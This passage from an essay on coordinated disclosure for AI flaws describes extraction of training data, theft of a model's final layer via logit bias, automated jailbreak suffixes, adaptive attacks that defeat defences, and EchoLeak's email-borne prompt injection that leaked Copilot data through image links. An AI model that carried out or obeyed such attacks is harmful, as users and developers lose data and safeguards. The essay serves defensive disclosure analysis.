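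Blocking the repeated word was therefore a mitigation, and an experiment in the paper shows how much memorized text could have remained in the model. The team took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and gave gpt-3.5-turbo all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5 percent of them correctly. Given the same prompts, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation, completed 75 percent. Both models had evidently memorized the same passages, and the conversational training had hidden them without removing them. If OpenAI had checked its patch with ordinary prompts, it would have seen almost no leaks whether or not the passages were still there.

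*Retracing the Past* (2025) reports that when a model diverges, memorized text tends to appear after a sustained rise in the model's uncertainty about the next token. The paper does not claim that such a rise is enough to cause a leak. But if uncertainty does contribute to leaks, repeating a word is only one way to produce it, and a filter for repeated words would miss the others.

Removing the cause would mean changing what the model learns. Developers can delete duplicates from the training data, because models are more likely to memorize text that appears many times. Nasr and colleagues tested two models trained on deduplicated data and found that the total amount of extractable text fell only slightly, which they attributed to coarse deduplication. Developers can also remove personal details before training, but *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while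 Preserving Utility* (2026) cites work in which attackers accurately reconstructed the missing details from the surrounding text. It also cites evidence that fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller dataset, can make a model leak more personal information.

### The same deadline in 2025

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) was a more recent test of the ninety-day rule, involving four developers and the extraction of whole books. The team gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly, then kept asking for more if that worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the team tried automatically altered versions of the request until one worked.

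The best runs recovered 95.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1, which stopped after the first chapter. These figures count only long stretches of nearly identical text. The team used different settings for each model, so the figures are not a fair ranking. The team also chose books that an open model was already known to have memorized. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven books in copyright, recovered 10 percent or less.

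Ahmed and colleagues notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on September 9, 2025, and said they would wait ninety days before publishing. All but xAI acknowledged the report. On November 29 the team noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Claude's chat interface, but they do not attribute this to their report. The procedure still worked on some of the systems when the period ended on December 9, and they published anyway.

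The repeated-word exploit worked on ChatGPT but on no other commercial model that Nasr and colleagues tried, so it looked like one company's problem. The books experiment makes memorization look more like a flaw common to this class of models. All four models had learned long passages from their training data, and each developer had added different safeguards. Someone who reports an exploit to one company may therefore have evidence of a weakness in every company's models.

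It is also less clear whom the secrecy protected in this case. Few people would spend money on thousands of queries to read a book they could buy or borrow. The results matter more to authors and judges. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the judges in two US copyright cases, which were decided in the developers' favour with some limits, noted that the plaintiffs had shown no compelling evidence of substantial copying in the models' outputs. An embargo on that kind of evidence gives a vendor time to improve its safeguards, but also delays information that others could use against the vendor.

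### A flaw that a change to the interface could mostly close

The flaw reported in December 2023 concerned the weights themselves. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) showed that a customer could recover the last layer of some commercial models by sending ordinary queries to their APIs, the interfaces through which other software uses a model.

For each prompt, a language model computes h numbers, where h is the model's width, and multiplies them by a matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h, at about 100,000 tokens for GPT-4. But because each list of scores comes from only h numbers, at most h lists can be independent, and any others are combinations of those. An attacker can therefore learn h by collecting enough lists and counting the independent ones. The same calculation gives W multiplied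 by an unknown h-by-h matrix, which is close to having W itself.

The researchers knew of no commercial API that returned complete lists of scores. Some let customers raise or lower the chance of particular tokens, a feature called logit bias, and see the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. The researchers could work out the remaining scores by using these two features together over many queries.

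The researchers asked OpenAI for permission before trying this on its models. Finding the width of ada, an older model, cost $1, and recovering its whole final layer cost $4. For babbage, the figures were $2 and $12. The widths were 1,024 and 2,048, which nobody had previously confirmed. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 cost $200 and $800, and the researchers estimated that recovering the full layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000. They did not extract those layers because they wanted to protect the weights. OpenAI confirmed all the widths and asked the researchers not to publish those for GPT-3.5. They agreed and deleted the data they had taken. Their paper omits only the GPT-3.5 widths. It describes the method in full and includes the widths of ada and babbage, because OpenAI had since retired those models.

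According to the team's post, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they thought of the method in 2020 but saw no practical use for it until October 2023. They built a working version in November and notified vendors in December. After the ninety-day period, Google changed its API to limit customers' ability to combine logit bias with token probabilities in one query. OpenAI followed with a similar limit on March 3, 2024.

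The companies' other options all had drawbacks. Removing logit bias altogether would have stopped the attack, but also legitimate uses such as making a model answer in a fixed format. Adding random noise to the scores could have made the models less useful, and redesigning the final layer would have required extra computation. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the attack was ten times cheaper when an attacker could use both features at once, so the restriction made it more expensive but still possible. Their best method that did not use token probabilities needed 3.7 queries for each score, compared with 0.25 for the method they ran on OpenAI's models.

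This was also a mitigation, but a more robust one than blocking repeated words. It limits the information that leaves the system, so an attacker can't get around it by rewording a prompt. Removing logit bias would have been a complete fix, since Anthropic and other companies that had never offered it were not vulnerable. No comparable setting would have removed memorized text from ChatGPT.

APIs that show token probabilities still reveal some things about the models behind them. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used 20 such probabilities from a single query to identify the number format in which a model computes its scores. This worked on newer models including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0. The leak is far smaller than a layer of weights, and it is hard to see what harm an attacker could do with it.

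### How long each kind of remedy takes

A quick filter update is useful only if it stops more than the exact prompt in the report. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether it could. They used six published jailbreak methods and assumed that the developer had seen only a few successful examples of each. A second language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per method, asking for different kinds of harmful content. The researchers used these imitations and harmless requests to retrain a safeguard classifier that screened user prompts.

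After retraining on a single example of each method, the classifier cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240. For a variant of each method that the classifier had never seen, such as a different code for disguising the request, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 15. Across both sets of attacks, the average success rate was 12 percent without the imitations and about 1.3 percent with the largest number of them. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

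These results suggest that a private report is valuable even if the finder can't explain why the jailbreak works, because one working example may be enough to block many similar ones. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) use this kind of evidence to dispute Google's view that fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work.

Peng and colleagues measured how many examples a defence needs, but not how many days a company takes to notice a jailbreak and to test and deploy a new classifier. The variants came from the researchers, not from attackers trying to beat the new classifier, and the researchers acknowledge that people who knew how the defence worked might design attacks around it. They also warn against relying on it when a single harmful answer could do serious damage, since it starts only after a jailbreak has succeeded.

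Further safety training requires new tests, and ChatGPT's case suggests that it may hide a problem without removing it. Nasr and colleagues note that models can eventually forget memorized text, but that this may take several passes through new training data, and fine-tuning is usually much shorter than the original training. Full retraining lets the developer change the data from the start, but it can take months and cost a lot of money, and the new model may still memorize something else.

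| Remedy | What has to change | Dated example | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting the interface | Software around the model | Google and OpenAI restricted their APIs about 90 days after notice, by March 2024 | Slower, more expensive versions of the attack |
| Updating a filter or classifier | A separate screening system | Peng and colleagues retrained a classifier from one example per method in 2024, without timing a deployment | Variants, and methods nobody has reported |
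| Further safety training | The weights, followed by new tests | Conversational training had hidden most of ChatGPT's memorized text by 2023 | The memorized text |
| Retraining or replacing the model | Training data and weights | Claude 3.7 Sonnet had left Claude's chat interface 81 days after notice in 2025, for reasons Ahmed and colleagues do not give | Whatever the new model memorizes |

There are too few examples to establish how long fixes typically take. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish how long each developer takes to fix reported jailbreaks, which would give finders a better basis for setting a deadline. For now, finders mostly have to use deadlines developed for software.

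### What an embargo gains

The protection an embargo gives can end early if outsiders find the flaw themselves. Suppose they find it independently and at a steady rate, once every T days on average. The chance that at least one of them finds it during an embargo of t days is then 1 − exp(−t/T). For a ninety-day embargo, that chance is about 22 percent if outsiders find the flaw once a year on average, and about 95 percent if they find it every 30 days.

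**Illustration: chance that someone else finds the flaw before the embargo ends**

| Length of embargo | One discovery a year on average | One discovery every 30 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2% | 21% |
| 60 days | 15% | 86% |
| 90 days | 22% | 95% |
| 180 days | 39% | More than 99% |

The 60-day row matches a limit in the 2026 policy of Transluce, an AI research organisation. The two discovery rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but both cases from 2023 suggest the faster rate is closer. Other people found the repeated-word trick within about a month of Nasr, and Carlini and colleagues report that another team discovered the API flaw at around the same time. This evidence is biased, because flaws that nobody else finds produce no reports of rediscovery. Also, not everyone who finds a flaw will abuse it, and the other people who found the repeated-word trick didn't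 realise what they had found.

Suppose the vendor can deploy a filter in a week but needs six months to retrain the model. If the finder waits only for the filter before publishing, the flaw will probably stay secret until then, even at the faster rate of rediscovery. If the finder waits for the new model, someone else will almost certainly find the flaw first at the faster rate. At the slower rate, there is a 61 percent chance that nobody will, so waiting may still be useful. However, the filter will block the reported exploit for most of those six months, so secrecy during that time would mainly hinder people who would use the publication to develop variants.

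Those people are a real concern, because the classifier in Peng and colleagues' experiment blocked unseen variants less reliably than the attacks it had examples of. But while the finding was secret, companies could not act on it. Nasr and colleagues wanted to warn them against training models on private data without extreme safeguards, and a company that heard this in November 2023 could change its plans whether or not OpenAI ever retrained ChatGPT.

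A deadline can also change what the vendor does. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled how a body such as CERT/CC can use its choice of deadline to influence both how fast vendors produce a patch and how good the patch is. Pressure can speed up a software patch, but a ninety-day deadline probably can't do the same for a remedy that takes six months of retraining. It could instead encourage the vendor to block only the exploit in the report, because that is what reporters will test on the day of publication.

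The effort needed to find a flaw also matters. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a contest between software vendors, users and a hacker, in which releasing an update also discloses the flaw. It concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker needs little effort to search for unknown flaws. The repeated-word trick took little effort to find, since people came across it by typing odd requests into a chat window. That supports a short embargo for flaws of this kind, lasting until the vendor has deployed and tested a mitigation. It supports publishing quickly much less when a flaw took months of specialist work to find, or when one successful use could kill people.

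## The 2023 suffix attack: a flaw shared by many developers' models

In July 2023 a team based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University published a program that generates jailbreaks. The team had developed it on models whose weights anyone can download, but many of the jailbreaks also worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and a few worked on Claude. The companies got a few days' notice and blocked the published examples, but the program could produce as many new ones as anyone wanted. Tests in 2025 and 2026 suggest that no developer has removed the underlying weakness, although some have made it much harder to exploit.

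### Suffixes from open models that worked on closed ones

Most earlier jailbreaks were scenarios that people invented by hand. Zou, Wang and colleagues automated the work in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Their program leaves a harmful request unchanged and adds a string of text, called a suffix, after it. It then alters the suffix step by step to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing, because a model that has begun to agree will usually go on to answer. The program needs the model's weights because it uses the model's internal calculations to choose each alteration. The resulting suffixes look mostly like gibberish.

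To make a suffix work widely, the team optimized it on 25 harmful requests and several small open models at once, then tried it on 388 other requests. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the attack on closed models was an afterthought. The researchers had been attacking Meta's open chatbot when one of them, Zifan Wang, decided to try ChatGPT.

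| Commercial model | Request alone | With one suffix | With any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In these attack success rates, the team counted any reasonable attempt to do what the request asked, whether or not the instructions would have worked. The PaLM 2 rates are also somewhat inflated, because the team sampled eight answers to each request and counted a success if any of them complied.

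The table is weaker evidence of a shared flaw than it looks. Vicuna, the main open model, was trained on ChatGPT's answers, and attacks are known to transfer well between a model and its imitators. Claude 2 resisted almost completely, though Zou and colleagues suspected that a content filter in its chat interface was partly responsible. The results for PaLM 2 and Claude 1 still suggest that the problem was not largely confined to OpenAI's models, since Vicuna did not imitate either of them.

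### A few days' notice, then the whole method

Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication. The paper appeared on a Thursday, and Metz (2023) reported in The New York Times that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had learned of the method "earlier in the week". The paper does not mention notifying the makers of Falcon, Pythia and other open models on which the suffixes worked.

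The researchers published their full method and the code to run it. According to Metz, they held back some of the suffixes to prevent widespread misuse. This can't have achieved much, because anyone able to run the code could make more.

The researchers defended publication by arguing that the method was simple, similar techniques had already appeared, and any dedicated team would eventually have found it. They also expected publication to do little additional harm for the time being, since people were already sharing handwritten jailbreaks widely. They thought the risks would grow as language models began to take actions on their own, and wanted people to understand the problem before then.

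The argument about dedicated teams resembles Project Zero's old defence of publishing unpatched bugs. It doesn't account for people who couldn't have written the program but could download it. The argument about additional harm was reasonable in 2023, when Matt Fredrikson, one of the researchers, said that the direct harm from a chatbot's objectionable answers "may not be especially severe". That would be harder to argue for equivalent code published in 2026, because models can now give much more useful help with weapons and cyberattacks.

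### Blocked strings and new ones

WIRED wrote in August 2023 that each company had responded to the report by introducing blocks against the exploits in the paper, but that none had worked out how to stop such attacks in general. Zico Kolter, another of the researchers, sent the magazine new strings that worked on both ChatGPT and Bard, and said, "We have thousands of these." Schneier on Security's *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* (2023) had noted in July that OpenAI could patch the published example but that there were "infinitely more where that came from".

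Kolter compared the attack to a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, because attackers can use either one for many purposes. Programmers can fix a buffer overflow by checking the length of the input, and can avoid most overflows by using a programming language that checks it automatically. The researchers told Metz, however, that they knew of no way to prevent all suffix attacks. Experts had spent nearly a decade trying and failing to stop similar attacks on image recognition systems.

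### Whether the weakness belongs to the whole class

Later tests suggest that suffix attacks exploited more than a mistake in a few companies' training. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Nasr and Carlini had both worked on the suffix paper. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had generally used fixed lists of known attacks or automated attacks not tailored to the defence. The new team used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence, and success rates rose above 90 percent for most of the 12.

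The defences that failed worked in different ways. Two add markers or reminders to the prompt so that the model keeps to its user's task. Known attacks succeeded against these as little as 1 percent of the time, but an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Training a model on examples of attacks did not help much either. The success rate against one such model rose from 2 percent with known attacks to 96 percent with an adaptive one, and against another the adaptive attack always worked. Of four detectors that screen text for attacks, three missed more than 90 percent and the fourth missed 71 percent. A defence that relied on a hidden test failed 76 percent of the time against an attacker who didn't know about the test, and 95 percent against one who did.

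More than 500 people also competed to break the defences. On a subset of the tests, they collectively succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69 percent.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how much effort each attack took. They tested each defence mainly in isolation, although they report that combining detectors also failed to stop their attacks. A commercial product may have several layers of defence and staff who watch for abuse. The study is therefore good evidence that these defences can be broken, but it doesn't show how much effort it would take to break a well-defended product.

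Prompt injection may persist because a language model receives commands and data as one stream of text and has no reliable way to tell them apart. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compared it with SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into the data that a website sends to its database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, but the centre warned that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely and advised them to limit the damage it can do. That month OpenAI wrote about its Atlas browser that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams.

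The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found universal jailbreaks in recent commercial products. One for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took six hours of expert effort, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak elicited prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. It also worked in tasks where the model acts over many steps.

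AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. This comes from OpenAI's own account of its tests, summarized in Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*. The jailbroken model appeared to do as well as before on public tests of hacking skill, and so to be no less useful to an attacker. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so its experts no longer have to do all of this work by hand.

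Anthropic's models have the weakness too. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an attacking model to try four families of jailbreak on 7,826 harmful requests. It counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models from different companies agreed. The attacks produced 1,315 harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.8, 620 from Claude Fable 5 and 1,282 from Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 is newer than Fable 5 but gave about twice as many harmful answers, so resistance does not always improve from one version to the next. All three models resisted most attempts, and the totals do not show whether any single jailbreak was universal.

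### How much harder some models are to break

The strongest evidence that safeguards matter comes from FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. They used these to request help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber attacks. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75 percent of the 72 requests in one of these areas.

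| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure, from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is a statistical lower bound, because the team found no attack whose cost it could measure. All the costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would spend.

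The zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and AISI's results came from different kinds of test. Timm and colleagues used only prompts fixed in advance and left out attacks that adapt to their target, including the 2023 suffix search, because running them on this scale would have cost too much. AISI's testers could adjust their attacks as they went, and OpenAI had mitigated the specific ones they reported. The zero shows only that the model resisted the fixed prompts, so someone who read only the leaderboard could wrongly conclude that OpenAI had solved the problem.

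Timm and colleagues also expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks, so they wrote new versions that used the same techniques. Hundreds of these worked on the two weaker models. Grok's developer made some progress in biology, where the expert-chosen attacks included ten universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the newer model had about as many as the older one, or more.

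Xander Davies of AISI said in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, although his team still succeeded against every system. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports a similar rise, from minutes to several hours, over several generations of models. Davies attributed the improvement to engineering work on safeguards. A model's general capability explained less than 10 percent of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks, so developers cannot expect the problem to disappear as models become more capable.

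The several hours of expert work needed to find a jailbreak will deter a casual user but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. The attacker may also need to succeed only once, if the jailbreak then works on every request.

### Disclosure without a final fix

A vendor could block each suffix it received while the finder's program went on making new ones. A finder who insisted on waiting for a fix would therefore never publish, but publishing after the first block would reveal a method that still worked. There is also no single vendor to wait for. *Policy Pulse* describes universal jailbreaks as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs", because one finding can affect everyone who builds products on the model.

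Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more optimistic about conventional disclosure. They argue that companies can usually block a jailbreak once they know about it, so a finder can still report it under a limited embargo and publish afterwards. For flaws that affect several developers, they propose a clearinghouse that would notify all of them and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would also help developers share mitigations, for example by hosting data for training safeguard classifiers.

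In its launch post for the leaderboard, FAR.AI goes further and claims that every weakness the team found belongs to a known class of attack that already has a defence. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the team assembled its attacks largely from public techniques and so was bound to find mostly known weaknesses.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave are probably right about reported jailbreaks and simple variations on them. Their argument is weaker for attackers who adapt, as the defences trained on known attacks showed in 2025. Even against these attackers, blocking a jailbreak is worthwhile if the next one is hard to find. Replacing the GPT-5.5 jailbreak might take another six hours of expert effort. By contrast, Kolter could replace a blocked suffix in 2023 by picking another from a list of thousands.

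An embargo on a flaw like this gives developers time to mitigate it, but not to fix it. Days or weeks were enough to block the suffixes in the 2023 paper, since the companies had done so by the time WIRED reported on the attack. Ninety days would have let them test those blocks more thoroughly and perhaps add a classifier, but not remove the cause, because defences were still failing against adaptive attacks more than two years later. AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 were a better use of secrecy, because OpenAI could work on the reported attacks before the model's public launch.

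As with Spectre, the embargo can end once the main developers have a mitigation, with a fixed maximum in case one of them is slow. The finder still has to decide how much to publish. Nasr and colleagues released their adaptive methods because they thought researchers without strong tests would keep building defences that only appeared to work. Timm and colleagues gave frontier developers an unredacted report before release and published the success rates and costs without the working prompts. Governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can request the full version. A hospital choosing a chatbot can therefore see that Grok 4.5 was much easier to jailbreak than Claude Fable 5, while an attacker has to do more work to find out how to jailbreak either model.

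## EchoLeak, 2025: finding which layer of an AI product is at fault

In January 2025 the company Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from users of Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending them an email. Copilot is an AI assistant that answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies disclosed it publicly in June. EchoLeak was a prompt injection, so it relied on a weakness in language models that no developer has removed. Microsoft could still stop the leak because the attack also needed flaws in the ordinary software around the model.

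### From report to advisory

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date Aim's private report to January 2025, Microsoft's first repairs to April and the completed fix to May. Microsoft reserved a CVE number on April 9, according to GCVE's copy of the official record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Microsoft published its advisory on June 11, 131 to 161 days after the report, depending on the day in January. Aim released its research the same day. A strict ninety-day deadline would have expired by May 1, probably before the fix was ready.

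Customers did not have to install anything. In its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft wrote that it had "fully mitigated" the flaw and was issuing a CVE number only for transparency. Cloud companies used to publish nothing about a flaw if customers had no update to install. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft announced that it would issue CVE numbers for all critical flaws in its cloud services, whether or not customers had to act. Without that policy, Aim's report might have been the only public record of EchoLeak. The CVE record has a dash in place of the affected version, because customers do not hold copies of Copilot to check.

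The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported that Microsoft found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. Aim made the stronger claim that Microsoft had confirmed that no customers were affected. Customers could hardly check this themselves. Reddy and Gujral point out that a victim would have seen only what looked like a broken link or image, and the attacker could tell Copilot not to mention the email.

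Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but the National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both used the same standard formula and agreed that the attacker needed no password and no help from the victim. Microsoft also judged that the flaw let an attacker reach beyond the faulty component and alter some data as well as read it. The database's analysts accepted neither point. The judgment about reach alone would raise the score from 7.5 to 8.6, so more than half of the gap depends on whether Copilot and the data it can read count as one system or several.

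### The links in the chain

The attack began with an ordinary email containing no malware, so a spam filter was unlikely to stop it. When an employee asks Copilot a question, Copilot searches the organisation's data for relevant material and gives it to the model along with the question. An outsider's email can therefore end up in the model's input alongside confidential files. The victim had to ask a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email, but did not have to open it. Aim made retrieval more likely by writing an email that seemed relevant to many topics.

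Microsoft or its customers could break this link by keeping outside mail away from Copilot. Aim's accounts conflict on whether customers could have done so before the fix. Ravia's *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025) says that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. The Q&A in Aim Security's *EchoLeak* says organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external email. Both could be right if the setting came later, and Reddy and Gujral describe such options as reportedly part of Microsoft's patches. SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* warns that these controls may make Copilot less useful, which seems likely for anyone who deals with customers or suppliers by email.

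The email next had to pass a classifier that Microsoft had trained to detect prompt injections. It passed because its instructions seemed to be meant for the employee. Microsoft could retrain the classifier on examples like Aim's, but this would only mitigate the problem, because legitimate emails often contain instructions to their readers too. Ravia also notes that good collections of real prompt injections are scarce.

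Copilot, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 according to Ravia, then followed the email's instruction to pick out the most sensitive information from the rest of the model's context. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source directs a model to data the source has no right to see. OpenAI could train the model to resist such instructions better. Microsoft could choose another model, or label outside text so that the model treats it as information only. Neither repair is dependable, since adaptive attacks have beaten both kinds of defence. Aim's Gruss told Fortune (2025) that the long-term fix would require a fundamental redesign of how AI agents are built.

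The attack also had to send the stolen data out of Copilot. Copilot put the data into a web address in its answer, so that whoever ran the site at that address would receive it. Microsoft had written a filter to remove outside links, but it did not recognise every valid way of writing one. This was an ordinary bug that Microsoft's programmers could fix without changing the model, either by making the filter recognise every form of link the display accepts or by no longer displaying links. Amazon stopped displaying links when its assistant Amazon Q for Business had a similar flaw, according to *Trust No AI* (2024). *Trust No AI* also describes an earlier Copilot flaw, discovered in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which a malicious email also led to a link carrying private data, though that attack worked only if the user clicked the link.

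EchoLeak worked without a click because browsers load images automatically and Aim had Copilot present the address as an image. Copilot's web page let browsers load images only from approved sites, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request, so the data left through Microsoft's own systems. Microsoft could restrict that service or remove it from the list, which was also a normal software repair. If Microsoft had fixed only this fault, a user could still have clicked a link that the filter had missed.

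The attacker needed every defense to fail, so one reliable repair was enough to stop this attack. Suppose the classifier misses one malicious email in ten and the model obeys one in ten of those it reads. Each email then has a 1 percent chance of success. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63 percent chance that at least one works. Retraining the classifier or the model would lower these rates, but a filter that removed every outside address would reduce the chance to zero.

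Blocking one route for stolen data does not block the others, however. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar flaw called ShadowLeak, which affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email told the agent to find private data and visit a web address containing it. The agent made the request from OpenAI's servers, so no rule in the user's browser could have blocked it. A finder reported ShadowLeak in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

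Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, noted when EchoLeak came out that he had already seen similar leaks in a dozen products. He expects them wherever a system combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Microsoft has also kept finding flaws in Copilot. Its *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on June 4, describes another command injection that lets an outsider obtain information over a network.

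### Changing one layer at a time

Aim could trace EchoLeak through Copilot because several of the safeguards were visible from outside, but often a finder has only a bad answer to work from. The usual way to find the faulty part of a system is to hold the input fixed and change one part at a time. For EchoLeak, the input would be the email, the rest of the mailbox and the employee's question. Because a model's answers to the same input vary, the tester has to run each set-up several times and compare how often each one fails.

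| Change | What a different result would suggest | Who can make the change |
|---|---|---|
| Send the same text to the bare model | The product around the model causes or prevents the failure | Anyone, if the developer offers the model separately, but only the vendor knows exactly what text the product sends |
| Use another version of the model | The weakness came or went with a change in the weights | Outsiders, while the developer still offers both versions |
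| Remove the system prompt | The deployer's instructions cause or prevent the failure | Outsiders on the bare model, but only the vendor inside the product |
| Switch off the safeguard classifier | The classifier was blocking some attempts | The vendor, or testers to whom it gives special access |
| Use the same model in another application | The first application has a fault that the second does not | Anyone who can use both |

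If an outsider had sent Aim's email and some invented secrets directly to GPT-4, the model would probably have written out the address containing the secrets. Nothing would have leaked, because the model on its own only returns text and does not load images. The test would have distinguished the model's following of the email's instructions from the application's mistake of sending the result to a stranger. It would not have reproduced Copilot exactly, since an outsider could only guess at Microsoft's system prompt and at how Copilot arranged the material it retrieved. Aim had this difficulty with retrieval. It did not know what software Copilot used to match emails to questions, so it could not calculate which wording would work best and used a simpler approach.

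Microsoft's injection classifier failed to stop the EchoLeak email, so switching it off would have made no difference. A tester could misread that result as showing that the classifier had nothing to do with the leak. To find out whether repairing a safeguard would work, the tester has to make it stricter and see whether the failure stops. Only Microsoft could do this with the classifier or the link filter.

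The layers after the model are easier to test because they are ordinary software. Microsoft could save one of Copilot's bad answers and feed it to the display code before and after a change. Because no model is involved, each version of the code should give the same result every time. An outsider can get close to this by asking the assistant for a harmless link to a website they control. Outsiders can also read the rules about approved image sites, since a web page sends them to every visitor's browser. Aim read through Copilot's list to find services that might pass a request on.

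This procedure identifies where a repair would work, but there may be several such places, and it can't establish which company should have made the repair. That mattered little for EchoLeak, because Microsoft ran every layer and depended on another company only for the model. It matters more when a small company builds a customer-service assistant on someone else's model. The small company can remove outside links from the assistant's answers, but only the model's developer can retrain the model, and the developer may have no control over the links.

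A finder in that position should usually tell the small company first, because it can stop the leak soonest. The developer also needs the results from the bare model, since other companies' products may have the same weakness. If the finder can't tell who is responsible, a coordinator can help. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes FLARE-AI, a system that can pass reports to CERT/CC. CERT/CC and the university's AI security team then review them and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators.

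### When an AI flaw gets a CVE number

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, 2026, define a vulnerability as a weakness that an attacker can exploit to harm a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also includes "conditions or behaviors" that allow someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. A vendor or other organisation that assigns CVE numbers may not refuse one solely because the product uses AI. It should assign a number whether or not a fix exists, and if it can't decide after a reasonable effort, it should lean towards assigning one.

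A vendor that the programme has authorized to assign numbers usually gets the first chance to do so. If the flaw is already public and the vendor refuses or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation decides whether a vulnerability exists and can direct someone else to number it. If the flaw is still secret and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder has to go through a dispute procedure, which gives a frustrated finder a reason to publish first. These rules also give vendors a lot of influence over how the catalogue treats AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* reports that Lindsey Cerkovnik, of the US cybersecurity agency that funds the programme, said at a conference in April 2026 that AI companies "should be better represented" in the programme.

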